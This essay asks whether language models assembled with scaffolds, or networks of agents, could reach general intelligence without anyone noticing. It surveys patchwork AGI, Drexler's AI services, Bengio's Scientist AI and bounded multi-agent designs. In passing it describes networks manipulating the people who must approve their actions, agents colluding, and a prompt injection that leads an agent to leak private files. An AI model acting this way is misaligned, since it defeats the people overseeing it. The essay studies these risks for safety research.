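# Could language models that are not agents be combined into a general intelligence without anyone noticing?

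## What the question asks, and how a text predictor becomes part of a system that acts

A large language model is a neural network that produces likely continuations of a given text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, and so do programs that now write software, search the web and fill in forms. In these systems, ordinary software gives the model instructions, stores its replies and carries out actions. Engineers can also connect several models, so that one writes a draft and another corrects it.

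The question is whether a combination of models that only answer when called could reach general intelligence, meaning roughly human-level ability across most cognitive tasks, without anyone noticing. People who test the models one at a time could miss it, because the combined system might have abilities that no single model has. How plausible that is depends on what each part contributes.

### One call to a language model

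A model takes in and puts out tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a fixed vocabulary of very roughly 100,000. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one:

$$P(x_k \mid x_1, \dots, x_{k-1})$$

*Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example "The capital of Germany is", after which a good model puts most of the probability on "Berlin". To get more than one token, software picks one from the distribution, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. A "call" usually means this whole process, from the text sent in to the last token of the reply.

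Shanahan (2022) argues in *Talking About Large Language Models* that a user who types "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is in effect asking which words are most likely to come next, given the mass of text that people have published. "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer. Even a chatbot needs more than the bare model, because a question followed directly by its answer is not an especially likely piece of text. In Shanahan's example, the software places a hidden sample dialogue between a user and a knowledgeable assistant before the user's question, so that a helpful answer becomes the likely continuation. Further training on human ratings makes replies that people approve of more likely, but Shanahan thinks the model is still doing essentially the same thing.

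*LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) objects to the word "just", because the same reductive reasoning would let one say that models only crunch numbers and do not even predict words. Shanahan's position is closer to this than it sounds, since he stressed how many tasks that demand intelligence in people reduce to next-token prediction, given a good enough model. The mechanism therefore sets no obvious limit on ability, but it does determine what carries over from one call to the next.

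A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next unless someone sends it again. Ordinary use doesn't change the model's weights (the numbers set by training). Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the developer's guide to its Claude models, describes the interface as stateless, which means the customer's software sends the full conversation with every request. The earlier replies in that history need not have come from Claude; a developer can write them, and the next reply will still follow on from them. Anthropic is testing a feature that keeps a conversation on its servers, but a thread expires five minutes after the last request, and the storage is outside the model. Between calls the model computes nothing for that user, so nothing there could be pursuing a goal. A single reply may well contain a plan, or the voice of a character who has one, but it still ends at its last token.

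### Building a system that books a trip

Suppose someone wants three nights in Lisbon in May, flights and hotel for two people, for no more than €900.

The prompt consists of the request and the instructions that the software adds around it. This text, which people wrote, gives the model its goal. A model called once with this prompt returns an itinerary that may be sensible, but the flight times and prices come from patterns in old training text, and the model has not booked any seats.

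A short program can append the reply to the prompt and call the model again with an instruction to do the next step. The first reply lists the decisions to be made (dates, airport, part of town), and later replies settle them one by one. This loop lets the system work over many steps, but it is entirely in the program, since the model still handles one text at a time.

The text grows with every pass, but each model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens for one call. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that once the history passes a threshold, the software running OpenAI's coding agent Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents it. A trip booker can do the same. It can also save the budget and the name of the hotel the user turned down to a file, then read the file back next week. The file gives the system a memory that outlasts a call. This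 memory is stored outside the model, and any detail not written to the file is lost.

The system can start to affect the world when the prompt also lists tools, such as a flight search and a payment form, with a description of each and the inputs it needs. If the model's reply requests a search in the agreed format, the program runs it, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. Bolin explains that in Codex this cycle repeats until a reply contains a message for the user and no further tool request, and that one user request could set off hundreds of tool calls. Tools give the system current information and the power to change things, and these abilities depend on several parts of the system. The model's output determines the tool and inputs, the airline's database supplies the fares, and the program's rules determine whether a payment goes through.

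A fare for the wrong weekend could pass through all of this, so the system needs a check. Ordinary code can compare the total with €900 and the hotel dates with the flights. When the test requires judgement, such as whether the reviews support "quiet street", a separate model call can assess the draft and send back criticism. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* calls this arrangement an evaluator-optimizer. The same guide recommends basing each step on results from the environment and limiting the number of rounds. The check adds error correction, which is only as good as the rules or the extra call that provides it.

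Finally, a second model can take over the hotel search. A model called the orchestrator splits the task, writes instructions for the hotel and flight searches, and combines the results from the worker models that carry them out. A worker may be a cheaper model or the same model with a different prompt, and the hotel worker may never see the flights. The gain comes from how the calls are arranged, since in Anthropic's experience models generally do better on a complex task when a separate call handles each consideration.

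The system has now bought the tickets, which no component could have done alone, because the bare model cannot contact the airline and the program cannot understand a hotel review. It is much harder to say how much of the ability was in the model from the start and how much the other components added.

### Agents, scaffolds and two definitions of general intelligence

The scaffold is the software that supplies the model's prompts, memory, tools and control loop. Many engineers, including Bolin, call it a "harness". The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines scaffolding broadly as any additional software that helps an AI system perform a task, such as a calculator. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) uses the word more narrowly, for software that structures the calls to a system to facilitate the pursuit of goals. An assembled system is one or more models and their scaffold, considered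 as a whole.

An agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps by choosing actions and responding to their results. A non-agentic model answers or predicts when asked and pursues no goal between requests. A system assembled from such models may or may not be an agent. Anthropic distinguishes workflows, in which code written in advance fixes the path, from agents, in which the model's own output directs the process. The trip booker could be either, and a customer could not tell which from the tickets. If the programmer fixed the order (flights, hotel, sum, ask the user), the system is a workflow and the model only supplies the details of each step. If each of the model's replies determines what happens next, including whether to drop Friday and try Thursday, the system is an agent.

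*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, defines an agent more strictly, as a system that plans, adapts and acts on its environment "with little to no human oversight". A booking system that needs a person's approval before every payment might not qualify.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the more troublesome term. Casper and colleagues use it for AI that can do most cognitive work as well as humans, and they take this to imply that the AI is highly autonomous and can do most economically valuable remote work. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) instead compare AI with a single well-educated adult. They take ten broad abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence, including reasoning, working memory and speed,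 weight each at 10%, and call a system AGI only if it scores 100%. They say explicitly that they are measuring minds, not economic value. GPT-4 scored 27% on their test, and GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025. Both scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things.

A system can meet one definition of AGI and fail the other. Suppose an assembled system does most remote jobs as well as people do, but remembers only through files that its scaffold reads back to it. It meets the Singapore definition. But Hendrycks and colleagues want to test the underlying ability and are wary of workarounds, so a strict examiner could again give it zero for memory storage, which would cap its total score at 90%. Conversely, a model that passes all ten parts of the test when questioned, but never starts anything on its own, would be AGI for Hendrycks and colleagues. It would not meet the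 Singapore definition, because it lacks autonomy.

If general intelligence implies autonomy, asking whether non-agents could combine into a general intelligence includes asking whether they could combine into something close to an agent. On the psychometric definition, those two questions could have different answers.

### Three senses of "unnoticed"

The people responsible may not know that a system exists or is running, in which case it is an unknown system. *Visibility into AI Agents* describes how the conditions for this arise when a company offers a model and users join it to other components. For example, some used the AutoGPT framework to chain calls to GPT-4 and give it tools. The company may see only a stream of requests, because somebody else built the agent. This shows how a system could escape its provider's attention, but not that a generally intelligent one has. The relevant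 evidence consists of logs, inventories and ways of tracing which requests belong together.

Even when everyone knows about a system, tests can miss what it can do. An examiner who questions the bare model about Lisbon fares will conclude that it cannot book travel, but the model with its scaffold can. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar argument about safety tests. Inferring an agent's behaviour from a model's answers requires assuming that differences in inputs, outputs, interactions and internal processing do not affect behaviour. The paper presents its evidence against that assumption as preliminary and treats the question as open. Casper and colleagues likewise warn that results may depend substantially on how the evaluators configured the system, and they want evaluation reports to record the set-up. They also note that tests can overstate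 ability, since agents often prove less reliable in real work than benchmarks suggest. It would help to test the whole system in several configurations and compare the results with what it does in use.

The ability may also be in plain view while people disagree about whether it counts as general intelligence. In 2023 a research team reported "sparks" of general intelligence in an early frontier model. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, notes that people largely agreed on what the model did and argued over what to call it. He also assessed the claim that current systems are AGI because they outdo a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using 2024–2025 evidence, he found that the claim held under only one of five families of definition, the performance-based one. He did the scoring alone, so the exact tally deserves little weight, but one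 would expect definitions that measure different things to give different results. More test results will not settle a dispute like this unless people first agree on a criterion.

Showing that AGI could go unnoticed in one of these senses shows nothing about the other two. For example, someone with a complete log of every running system could still miss an ability that nobody had tested for, and even a perfect test of abilities would not settle whether to call the system AGI.

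### The premise in 2026

The premise that the parts are not agents fits the models of about 2020 to 2023 better than those of 2026. Shanahan was writing about models that continued text, and in AutoGPT, nearly everything that made GPT-4 act came from the software around the model. Developers have since trained models to do much of the planning and tool use themselves. Casper and colleagues report that the deployment of agents rose sharply during 2025 and that the agents became more autonomous.

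The bare interface has changed less. A 2026 model is still idle between calls, and software still has to supply its history. But a simple loop can now accomplish much more, because the model has already been trained to work inside one. A 2026 agent's success is therefore weak evidence about what non-agentic parts could do together, since the agency may have come from the model itself. The literal question still matters, because Casper and colleagues list non-agentic AI among their research priorities, as a safer guardrail for agents, and anyone who builds such guardrails will want to know whether the parts stay non-agentic when combined.

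### Where the positions part

Some people hold that general ability could first appear in a system assembled from models and other software, before anyone recognised it. Others agree that such systems may become very capable but deny that they must therefore be agents. A third group expects general ability to come from training, or to require something entirely different from language models, and thinks assembly would add little. The three groups disagree about how much a scaffold adds to one model, how much combining many models adds, whether agency can arise from parts that lack it, and how anyone would find out.

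## The case that general ability could first appear in an assembled system, unrecognised

An early version of this case, from 2023, compared a language model on its own to a person with an automatic command of language, who could talk fluently about almost anything but could not hold on to a goal, check their own work, remember last week or see. The programs AutoGPT, BabyAGI, Reflexion and HuggingGPT had just given models rough substitutes for all of these missing abilities. Proponents called the result a language model cognitive architecture, after psychologists' computer models of the mind, and thought it a plausible route to human-level AI.

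### What the add-ons of 2023 supplied

The most important addition was executive function, the psychologists' term for the ways a brain controls its own thinking, such as choosing a goal or noticing an error. With a bare model, the user does this job by deciding what she wants, writing a prompt, judging the answer and trying again if it is poor. AutoGPT used further model calls for these steps, in a loop like the trip booker's. One call split the user's goal into subgoals, and others judged whether each was complete.

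To provide memory for particular events, the program saved text from earlier steps and pasted whatever best matched the current situation back into the prompt. HuggingGPT supplied something like senses. Its prompt described image and audio tools from a public library, and ChatGPT chose among them. With between one and 40 examples of a correct request, it could use a tool, though not reliably.

Proponents expected the gains to multiply because each faculty makes the others more useful. Suppose the system fails to order a hairbrush online. It can call the language model again to identify which part of the task was hard. Searching memory with that answer works better than searching for "hairbrush" alone, so the system may find earlier orders from similar websites, or a time when a shop used another name for the item. Those memories improve the next plan.

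They also expected many people to contribute. Training a leading model takes enormous computing power, but anyone who could write a script and pay for model calls could improve the software around one, and much of that software was free to copy. If they were right, a general system might result from a long series of small changes by many programmers.

Proponents liked that these systems did much of their thinking in English, where people could read it, and their argument was not mainly a warning that nobody would notice. They did, however, expect the transcripts to grow longer than anyone could read. They admitted that AutoGPT got stuck in loops and had achieved little of practical use, and that larger models might overtake the whole approach. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, describes a fairly broad consensus that even today's more heavily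 trained models, with tools and retrieval added, fall short of human-level AGI. It lists continual learning and robust decision-making in interactive environments among the missing ingredients.

### A patchwork of agents

Most safety methods assume that AGI will arrive as a single system, built by an institution that can test it before release. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), also from Google DeepMind, suggests that AGI may instead first appear as a "patchwork AGI", a network of agents that together can perform any task humans routinely perform, although no single agent can. The idea builds on Eric Drexler's earlier picture of advanced AI as a collection of separate services.

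The argument starts with the uneven skills of AI models. A model may reason at PhD level about a hard problem and then make an embarrassing mistake on an easy one. Agents also differ in their tools and scaffolds, and a scaffold that helps in one field because it builds in that field's way of reasoning may hurt in others. Agents therefore have different weaknesses, and one agent's strength can make up for another's weakness.

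The next premise is that a frontier model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses choose something cheaper that is good enough. This creates demand for large numbers of specialised agents. An orchestrator can then send each task to the agent with the most skill or the right tools, and split up any task that no single agent can do alone. Tomašev and colleagues call AGI of this kind a "state of affairs" rather than an entity, by which they mean a mature economy of agents in which people mostly direct the agents and verify their work.

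All of this requires that agents from different companies can find and talk to each other. Shared standards make that easier. For example, Anthropic's Model Context Protocol connects AI systems to outside data and tools, and the Agent2Agent protocol lets agents exchange messages. Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of such standards may matter as much as progress in the agents' skills. If connecting an agent stays expensive, the network will remain sparse and general ability will come later. If the cost falls close to zero, the network could grow faster than its safeguards.

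The paper's example is a financial analysis. An orchestrator, Agent A, asks Agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts revenue and net income from the filings, Agent D runs code to analyse the trends, and Agent A combines the results into a summary. Together they produce an analysis that none of them could produce alone. Agent C, at least, could be a non-agentic model, since it only extracts figures when asked.

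### Whether the group beats its best member

The example is weaker than it looks. No member can write the analysis because each one has a different tool. Give a single good model the search engine, the parser and the code runner, as in the trip booker, and it could probably write the analysis itself. Nobody disputes that a group can pool abilities. For general ability to appear in the group *first*, pooling has to beat handing everything to the best single model. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, write a condition of this kind as

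$$g(f_1, \dots, f_n, \mathcal{I}) > \max_{i} f_i(x)$$

where $f_i(x)$ is what agent $i$ achieves alone on task $x$, and $g$ is what the group achieves when its members interact in the manner $\mathcal{I}$. Adding agents, or improving them, does not guarantee that the inequality holds. A million agents that never read each other's output are just a million separate agents.

The argument depends on the premise about cheap specialists, which is weaker than the others. Genewein and colleagues observe that specialisation in today's AI collectives is often superficial. The "specialists" are typically one generalist model with different prompts, and the gains often come from working in parallel. They think it is unclear whether this will last.

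Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year, so a job costing $1 billion today would cost roughly $15,000 in eight years. As any given level of ability gets cheaper, using a specialist saves less in dollars, and that saving still has to cover the work of finding the specialist and checking its output. Tomašev and colleagues anticipate part of this argument and reply that specialists may remain slightly cheaper. A slight saving may be enough for a company with millions of near-identical requests, but it is less clearly enough for the rare and odd tasks that a general intelligence also has to handle.

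*Position* (2026), which calls agentic systems a foreseeable pathway to AGI, argues that a system which splits tasks among agents with different biases will outdo a single model that only gets larger. The argument starts from the no free lunch theorem, which implies that no learning method can be best at every conceivable task. But the theorem applies equally to the splitter and its agents taken together as one method, so it doesn't by itself show that they will do better. The argument has to rest on the structure of real tasks, and researchers would have to measure how well a given division of labour fits that structure.

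The nearest thing to a natural experiment comes from MoltBook, a social media site where more than two million AI agents post, comment and react. Li and colleagues planted agents that looked like ordinary members. These agents posted tasks with known answers, then stayed out of the discussion. On very hard exam questions, the community did far worse than frontier models working alone. It rarely combined information from several contributors, and its members often failed to take turns counting. The main reason was that most posts got no reply. When agents did engage, they could often combine the information correctly.

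This is good evidence that general ability does not appear just because many agents are in one place. It is weaker evidence about the patchwork that Tomašev and colleagues describe, where an orchestrator assigns the work or agents pay each other for it, because no agent on MoltBook had to answer another.

### An archipelago of experts

Even a patchwork that worked might not count as general intelligence. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) distinguish capability from intelligence, which they take to be the use of a few compact ideas to solve a broad range of problems. Their main example is the inverse square law, which describes gravity, electrostatics and sound, so someone who understands it in one field can apply it in another. A pocket calculator contains many efficient methods but cannot draw an analogy between them. A gifted mathematician,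 they write, is not just "a vast assemblage of diverse calculators", and is typically rather poor at calculation. They describe intelligence as doing "more with less", and a system that gains abilities only by adding specialists would not fit that description.

Kilov (2026), in *Emergence is Overrated*, replies that this standard would disqualify most human thinking. He cites an experiment by the psychologists Gick and Holyoak, who asked people how to destroy a stomach tumour with radiation without harming the tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Participants had read about a general who divides his army and attacks a fortress along several roads at once, but only 3 of 15 found the solution when nobody told them the story was relevant.

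Expertise also transfers poorly to other tasks. Radiologists were no better than other people at finding Waldo in a crowded picture, and more expert bridge players found it harder to adapt to arbitrary rule changes. Kilov infers that experts rely mostly on huge stores of specialised patterns. He argues that if we call that intelligence in people, we must, to be consistent, also call an "archipelago" of millions of specialised modules intelligent. On his view, AGI may already be arriving as narrow skills accumulate.

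He makes a good case that human thinking is less elegant than Krakauer and colleagues suggest, but it doesn't follow that an archipelago would be general. In another of Gick and Holyoak's experiments, every participant solved the tumour problem after being told to use the story. With that short hint, they could apply an idea from warfare to medicine, and Krakauer and colleagues treat this ease of instruction as a mark of human intelligence. Isolated modules would have no obvious way to use such a hint. People can also learn a new specialism, whereas an archipelago has no module for a task that nobody foresaw.

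The experiment also suggests what would be difficult for a patchwork. People failed largely because they didn't recognise what kind of problem they had, and Kilov himself says that recognising this takes knowledge of the subject. In a patchwork, the orchestrator would have to recognise the kind of problem and, for example, send a question about rays to the module on sieges. An orchestrator that could do this in every field would already have much of the general ability, and testers could look for it there.

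### Slow accumulation or a sudden jump

Tomašev and colleagues describe two ways a patchwork AGI could emerge. Skills may accumulate slowly as people add agents and tools, so that no particular day marks its arrival. Or ability may jump when someone introduces an orchestrator that is better at dividing tasks and choosing tools and scaffolds for each piece. The change could be quick because the specialists would already be in place, and an automated process might produce the new orchestrator. Tomašev and colleagues also don't rule out a patchwork with no central orchestrator, in which agents borrow or buy each other's skills.

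They warn that on either route, a patchwork AGI that emerges spontaneously "may not get immediately recognised". A developer can put a single model through standard tests, but a network has no developer to test it. If skills accumulate slowly, each addition looks minor. If a new orchestrator causes a jump in ability, the old test results remain accurate for every specialist but become badly misleading about the whole network. Everyone may know that the network exists, so the problem is mostly that tests miss its ability.

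The network could also include people. Tomašev and colleagues would still call it a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the objectives and hired humans for narrow jobs or physical work. Such a system would be harder to recognise, because from the outside it might look like ordinary outsourcing.

Some groups are trying to build such a network on purpose. *Holos* (2026) presents a web-scale society of agents as a viable route to AGI through collective intelligence. Groups with that aim will presumably watch for general ability, and Tomašev and colleagues accept that the developers of an intentionally modular AGI could add safeguards as they went. Tomašev and colleagues are concerned about networks that nobody designed as a whole.

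### From non-recognition to harm

If such a network reached general ability, developers could miss it because each tests its own agents and nobody tests the network. Nobody would then apply the precautions that people would demand for a known AGI. If the network started to do damage, responsibility would be spread among so many parties that none would have the information or the duty to stop it, and the damage could become catastrophic.

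The claim that nobody would test the whole system has decent support. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that failures in a group of agents do not break down into failures of individual agents, so governance has to target the interacting system. Gharbawi, in *The gathering swarm*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, expects benchmarks for single agents to miss collective intelligence, especially if it grows in small steps. A company that runs both the orchestrator and its workers can test them together at any time, but the whole system may go untested when the agents belong to different organisations. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, find that governing such settings requires information about the whole ecosystem, which no participant can obtain alone.

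The claim about safeguards needs correcting, because the main laws do not depend on anyone recognising an AGI. Gardhouse and colleagues show that the European Union's AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on AI systems mainly according to their intended use, and on general-purpose models according to advanced capability, with the amount of training computation as a proxy. New laws in California and New York cover only large developers. A small firm could therefore connect many modest models into something powerful without meeting any of these criteria, even if everyone recognised what it had done. Conversely, when agents run on a model that the EU already classes as a systemic risk, the model's provider has duties from the start. Recognition still matters, because a recognised AGI might prompt emergency measures that no current law contains, but the existing gaps have more to do with the criteria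 the laws use.

Some precautions also work when nobody has recognised that a network is intelligent. For example, a rule that a person must approve payments above a set limit still restrains the network. Tomašev and colleagues propose many such measures, including automatic halts when transactions between agents suddenly multiply. They add that a capable network might overwhelm or manipulate the people whose approval it needs.

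Spread-out responsibility is already a problem. Under the EU Act, companies that use agents are supposed to manage risks using information from the model's provider, and Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that they get enough detail in time. The makers of the tools that agents use often fall outside the Act's main categories. Tomašev and colleagues nonetheless think the liability problem is tractable, because company law already holds a firm liable as a single entity for what its employees do together. The analogy fits a fully automated company well but an open network badly, because a spontaneous patchwork would lack a firm's registration, assets and list of employees. The plan from Tomašev and colleagues fills this gap by requiring every agent to carry an identity tied to a legal owner.

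None of this leads to catastrophe unless the network also does something very harmful. Tomašev and colleagues mention collusion, cascading failures and a runaway growth in ability, and they note that pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high without communicating. Much of this could happen well below the level of AGI. Gharbawi compares the opacity of distributed systems to the financial crisis of 2008, which happened without any general intelligence. General ability would increase the possible damage and make the network harder to stop, but the chain of events leading to catastrophe does not depend on it.

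Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a network may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because regulators can observe messages and payments between agents more easily than the inner workings of one model. I think that is right for the kind of market they propose, with logged transactions, known owners and limits on each agent's access. But a patchwork that emerged by accident would have developed without these safeguards.

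### Future networks and models that work for longer

Tomašev and colleagues state that their framework concerns a large, integrated network of agents that does not exist yet. They also based their argument on models that could not complete long tasks as agents. They wrote that most models could manage only software tasks that would take less than three hours.

That picture is out of date. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November 2026 update from the evaluation organisation METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report fast gains in the abilities that matter for AI research and say that these abilities are getting harder to measure. Genewein and colleagues list, among other achievements of 2026, an AI-run conversion of a 500,000-line codebase from one programming language to another in under two weeks.

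Models that can work for longer make better parts for a network, and an orchestrator that can keep a project on course for days could make use of a larger one. But such models also weaken the reason for expecting general ability to appear first in a network. Combining models is most valuable when each has large gaps that the others can fill. If one model becomes good at nearly everything, general ability will appear in a system with a known developer. Genewein and colleagues discuss collectives mainly at that later stage, as a way for systems already at human level to go beyond it. Still, if evaluators are finding it harder to measure a single model, there is no guarantee that anyone will promptly notice its general ability, even when its developer is known.

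## The case that assembled ability need not make an agent

Tomašev and colleagues took the idea of AI as a collection of services from the engineer Eric Drexler, who had drawn a more hopeful conclusion from it. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) accepted that a collection of AI systems could eventually do all human intellectual work better than humans do. But he denied that the collection would have to be an agent, or that building it would require a generally capable agent.

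Drexler wrote the report between 2016 and 2018, when most discussions of superintelligence (ability far beyond the human level) were about a single agent that rewrote its own code, became better at rewriting it, and escaped control. He thought this picture came from treating the human mind as the model for every intelligent machine.

### Services instead of a mind

Drexler starts with a useful behaviour, which he calls a service, and asks what could supply it. His main example is a translator, which takes in one text, returns another, and is then finished. It may need wide knowledge to do this well, including history, psychology and chemistry. But if developers optimise it for both quality and low cost, any computation it uses for something other than translating is waste, and the optimisation will tend to remove it. A system could therefore know a great deal about the world and still do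 only one bounded task.

In the arrangement Drexler called comprehensive AI services, some providers can build complex services by coordinating simpler ones, as an orchestrator does. The collection is general because one of its services develops new ones. When a client wants something that no existing service can do, the development service interprets the request, asks for clarification, proposes a design, builds and tests the new service, and monitors it after release.

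One complaint about Kilov's archipelago of specialists is that it has no module for a task that nobody foresaw. Drexler's collection of services answers this complaint because a development service can build the missing module. The learning happens during development, so each released service can stay fixed. Drexler points out that we would still recognise the intelligence of a brilliant scientist who could no longer form long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues would give each fixed service a zero for memory storage, but the collection might deserve a higher score if they counted the development service as part of it.

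Drexler applied the same reasoning to runaway progress in AI. If AI can gradually take over all human tasks, it can take over AI research, and progress may then become very fast. But research consists of loosely connected jobs, such as designing chips, writing benchmarks and searching for better network designs. None of them requires a system that can do everything, so the technology improves without any program rewriting itself. This process can also produce agents, and Drexler expected people to want some of them. But he thought a self-rewriting general agent would be harder to build than the services and would offer customers nothing extra.

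Drexler had two reasons for thinking that a wide range of abilities does not give a system a unified purpose. One comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can serve any goal. People usually cite it as a warning that a very intelligent machine could have terrible goals. Drexler observed that it applies equally to small goals, such as translating this page by noon. Self-preservation and the pursuit of resources help mainly with goals that extend indefinitely into the future, and they would only hinder a translation.

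His other reason is that many systems with separate goals need not form one system with a single goal. A city has a vast range of expertise, but that does not imply that it has a plan.

These arguments show that a generally capable collection could lack a common purpose, but not that it will. Drexler himself expected the organisations that use AI services to pursue power and resources eagerly. He also called for research into how evolutionary pressures could produce strategic behaviour in systems that are nominally not agents.

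Engineering has also departed from Drexler's expectation that broad ability would come mostly from combining well-focused parts. The "specialists" that Genewein and colleagues describe are mostly the same general model. This weakens the argument from optimisation, because a general model prompted to translate has not been through a process that removed everything irrelevant to translation.

Drexler later applied the same approach to action, in a design he called an open agency. Some models and people propose plans, others assess them and choose one, and others carry it out and check the result. The whole system pursues a goal, but people can read the goal and stop the plan before it is carried out.

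### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues want to build one system with general ability but no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes agency as resting on intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning the ability to act on the world. They claim that an AI needs all three to escape human control in a dangerous way. A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, may be brilliant but has no affordances.

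Bengio and colleagues call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, as a chess program prefers winning to losing. A language model trained only to predict text has no such preference, but it learns to imitate people, who do have preferences. The researchers therefore propose a "Scientist AI" that explains what people write instead of continuing it.

The design has two parts. A world model proposes theories about what causes what, and gives each theory a weight that depends on how well it fits the data and how short it is:

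$$P(T \mid D) \propto P(D \mid T)\, 2^{-\ell(T)}$$

Here $D$ is the data, $T$ is a theory and $\ell(T)$ is the length of the theory in bits. An inference machine then estimates the probability that $Y$ is the answer to question $X$ by averaging over the theories:

$$P(Y \mid X, D) = \sum_T P(Y \mid X, T)\, P(T \mid D)$$

Nobody could compute this sum over all possible theories, so a neural network approximates it. Suppose two theories have equal weight, and one implies that a new drug will damage the liver while the other implies that it won't. Ordinary training might settle on either theory and could therefore miss the danger, but averaging the two puts the probability of liver damage at about 50%.

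The inference machine keeps no memory between questions, but this does not distinguish it from an ordinary language model. Its penalty on longer theories is a more distinctive safeguard. A theory that needs ten extra bits to describe a hidden agenda starts with $1/2^{10} = 1/1{,}024$ of the weight it would have without them. However, the penalty applies to the theories, not to the neural network that approximates the average, and that network might still acquire goals of its own during training.

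*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) makes a formal argument about that possibility. It places two main requirements on training. The first is that the training data present measurements and mathematical proofs as facts, and nearly everything else as a record that somebody said something. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, gives the example "Red is the best color". The training data would record only that a certain person said so. If a recorded statement makes a claim about the world, the predictor has to estimate separately whether the claim is true.

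The second requirement, consequence invariance, is that training must never reward the predictor for what happens after somebody uses its answers. LawZero gives the example of a footballer in Brazil's World Cup team who wants to predict the result correctly, and can do so by predicting that Brazil will lose and then playing badly. A predictor might learn to do something similar if its developers scored it on events it could influence. Bengio and colleagues would train it on a fixed set of past data, so that influencing events could not improve its score.

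Separate software controls how the answers are used. In another of LawZero's examples, a user asks whether a procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin, and the predictor puts the chance at 55%. Before releasing this number, the software has the predictor estimate how likely the release is to cause harm, compared with giving no answer. If that estimate is 30%, the software withholds the prediction.

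The main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, defined as one that would raise the odds of some specified harm beyond a set limit even with this check in place:

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the fraction of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with about the same error on the training objective, measured at the error level where this fraction is highest. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply this fraction. If one predictor in a trillion were dangerous and training could make such predictors at most a thousand times more common, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion.

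The proof takes only a few lines, and the harder task is arguing that both numbers are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. They imagine a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies and has to misjudge 100 risky replies to each of 100 users before the harm occurs. If one predictor in 100 made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the fraction that made all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$.

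They stress that this is only an illustration and that the theorem does not assume independence. This caution matters because a neural network's mistakes often have a common cause. A predictor with one blind spot for slow manipulation could get all 10,000 replies wrong, and the dangerous fraction might then be much closer to one in 100. Nobody can calculate either number directly. Experiments could refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare by finding many of them, but experiments alone could not confirm it.

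Progress in 2026 has been mainly theoretical. The paper states what the data preparation must achieve but doesn't give a finished method, and it leaves most tests of its assumptions for later. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Bengio had become more optimistic about AI risk because he saw a technical way forward, and the theorem clarifies what would have to be true for him to be right.

### Many agents, none of them general

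A third design allows goals but limits each agent's abilities and permissions. In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* (2026), Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues define an agent as anything that selects actions in pursuit of goals. This includes a language model with tools, so the parts of their proposed system are agents from the start. They claim that a capable system need not contain any broadly capable agent. A planner, a coder, an information retriever and a verifier could each be good mainly at their own job, with deliberate limits on what they can see, do and spend.

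Their example is an office assistant. No single agent in it should be able to do all three of the following: read private files, read untrusted web pages and send messages freely. Otherwise, instructions on a malicious page could cause the agent to send the files to a stranger. The same idea would work for the trip booker. The component that reads hotel reviews would have no access to the credit card, and the one that pays would accept only a hotel, a date and a price. A hostile review could still lead to a bad choice of hotel, but it could not empty the account.

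Hyland and colleagues also suggest how the system could gain skills. A more flexible component would solve a new problem once, and the solution would then become a narrow, reusable component whose success rate and cost people can measure. This process resembles Drexler's development service on a smaller scale.

They acknowledge that a bounded system gets less general ability from the same amount of computing, and that coordinating its specialists may use up whatever computing they save. Some work, such as research that crosses several fields, is hard to divide. Planning and persuasion are useful for both good and bad purposes, so designers can only separate these skills rather than leave them out, for instance by letting one component propose an action and requiring another to approve it.

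The orchestrator is the hardest part. If it needs general ability and access to everything, the system contains the powerful agent the design was supposed to avoid. Hyland and colleagues suggest giving orchestrators narrow instructions, having several of them check each other, and passing critical decisions to people. That could work well for familiar tasks, but a narrow orchestrator is likely to misdirect unfamiliar ones. The design looks more promising as a way to do known work safely than as a route to general intelligence, and its proponents do not say it is best for every purpose.

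### Why people might choose agents anyway

The argument about what customers will want is older than all three designs. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could be a tool like Google Maps, which works out a good route and displays it, while the driver decides whether to follow it. A "tool AI" would likewise calculate which action best served some aim, report it, and leave the action to a person.

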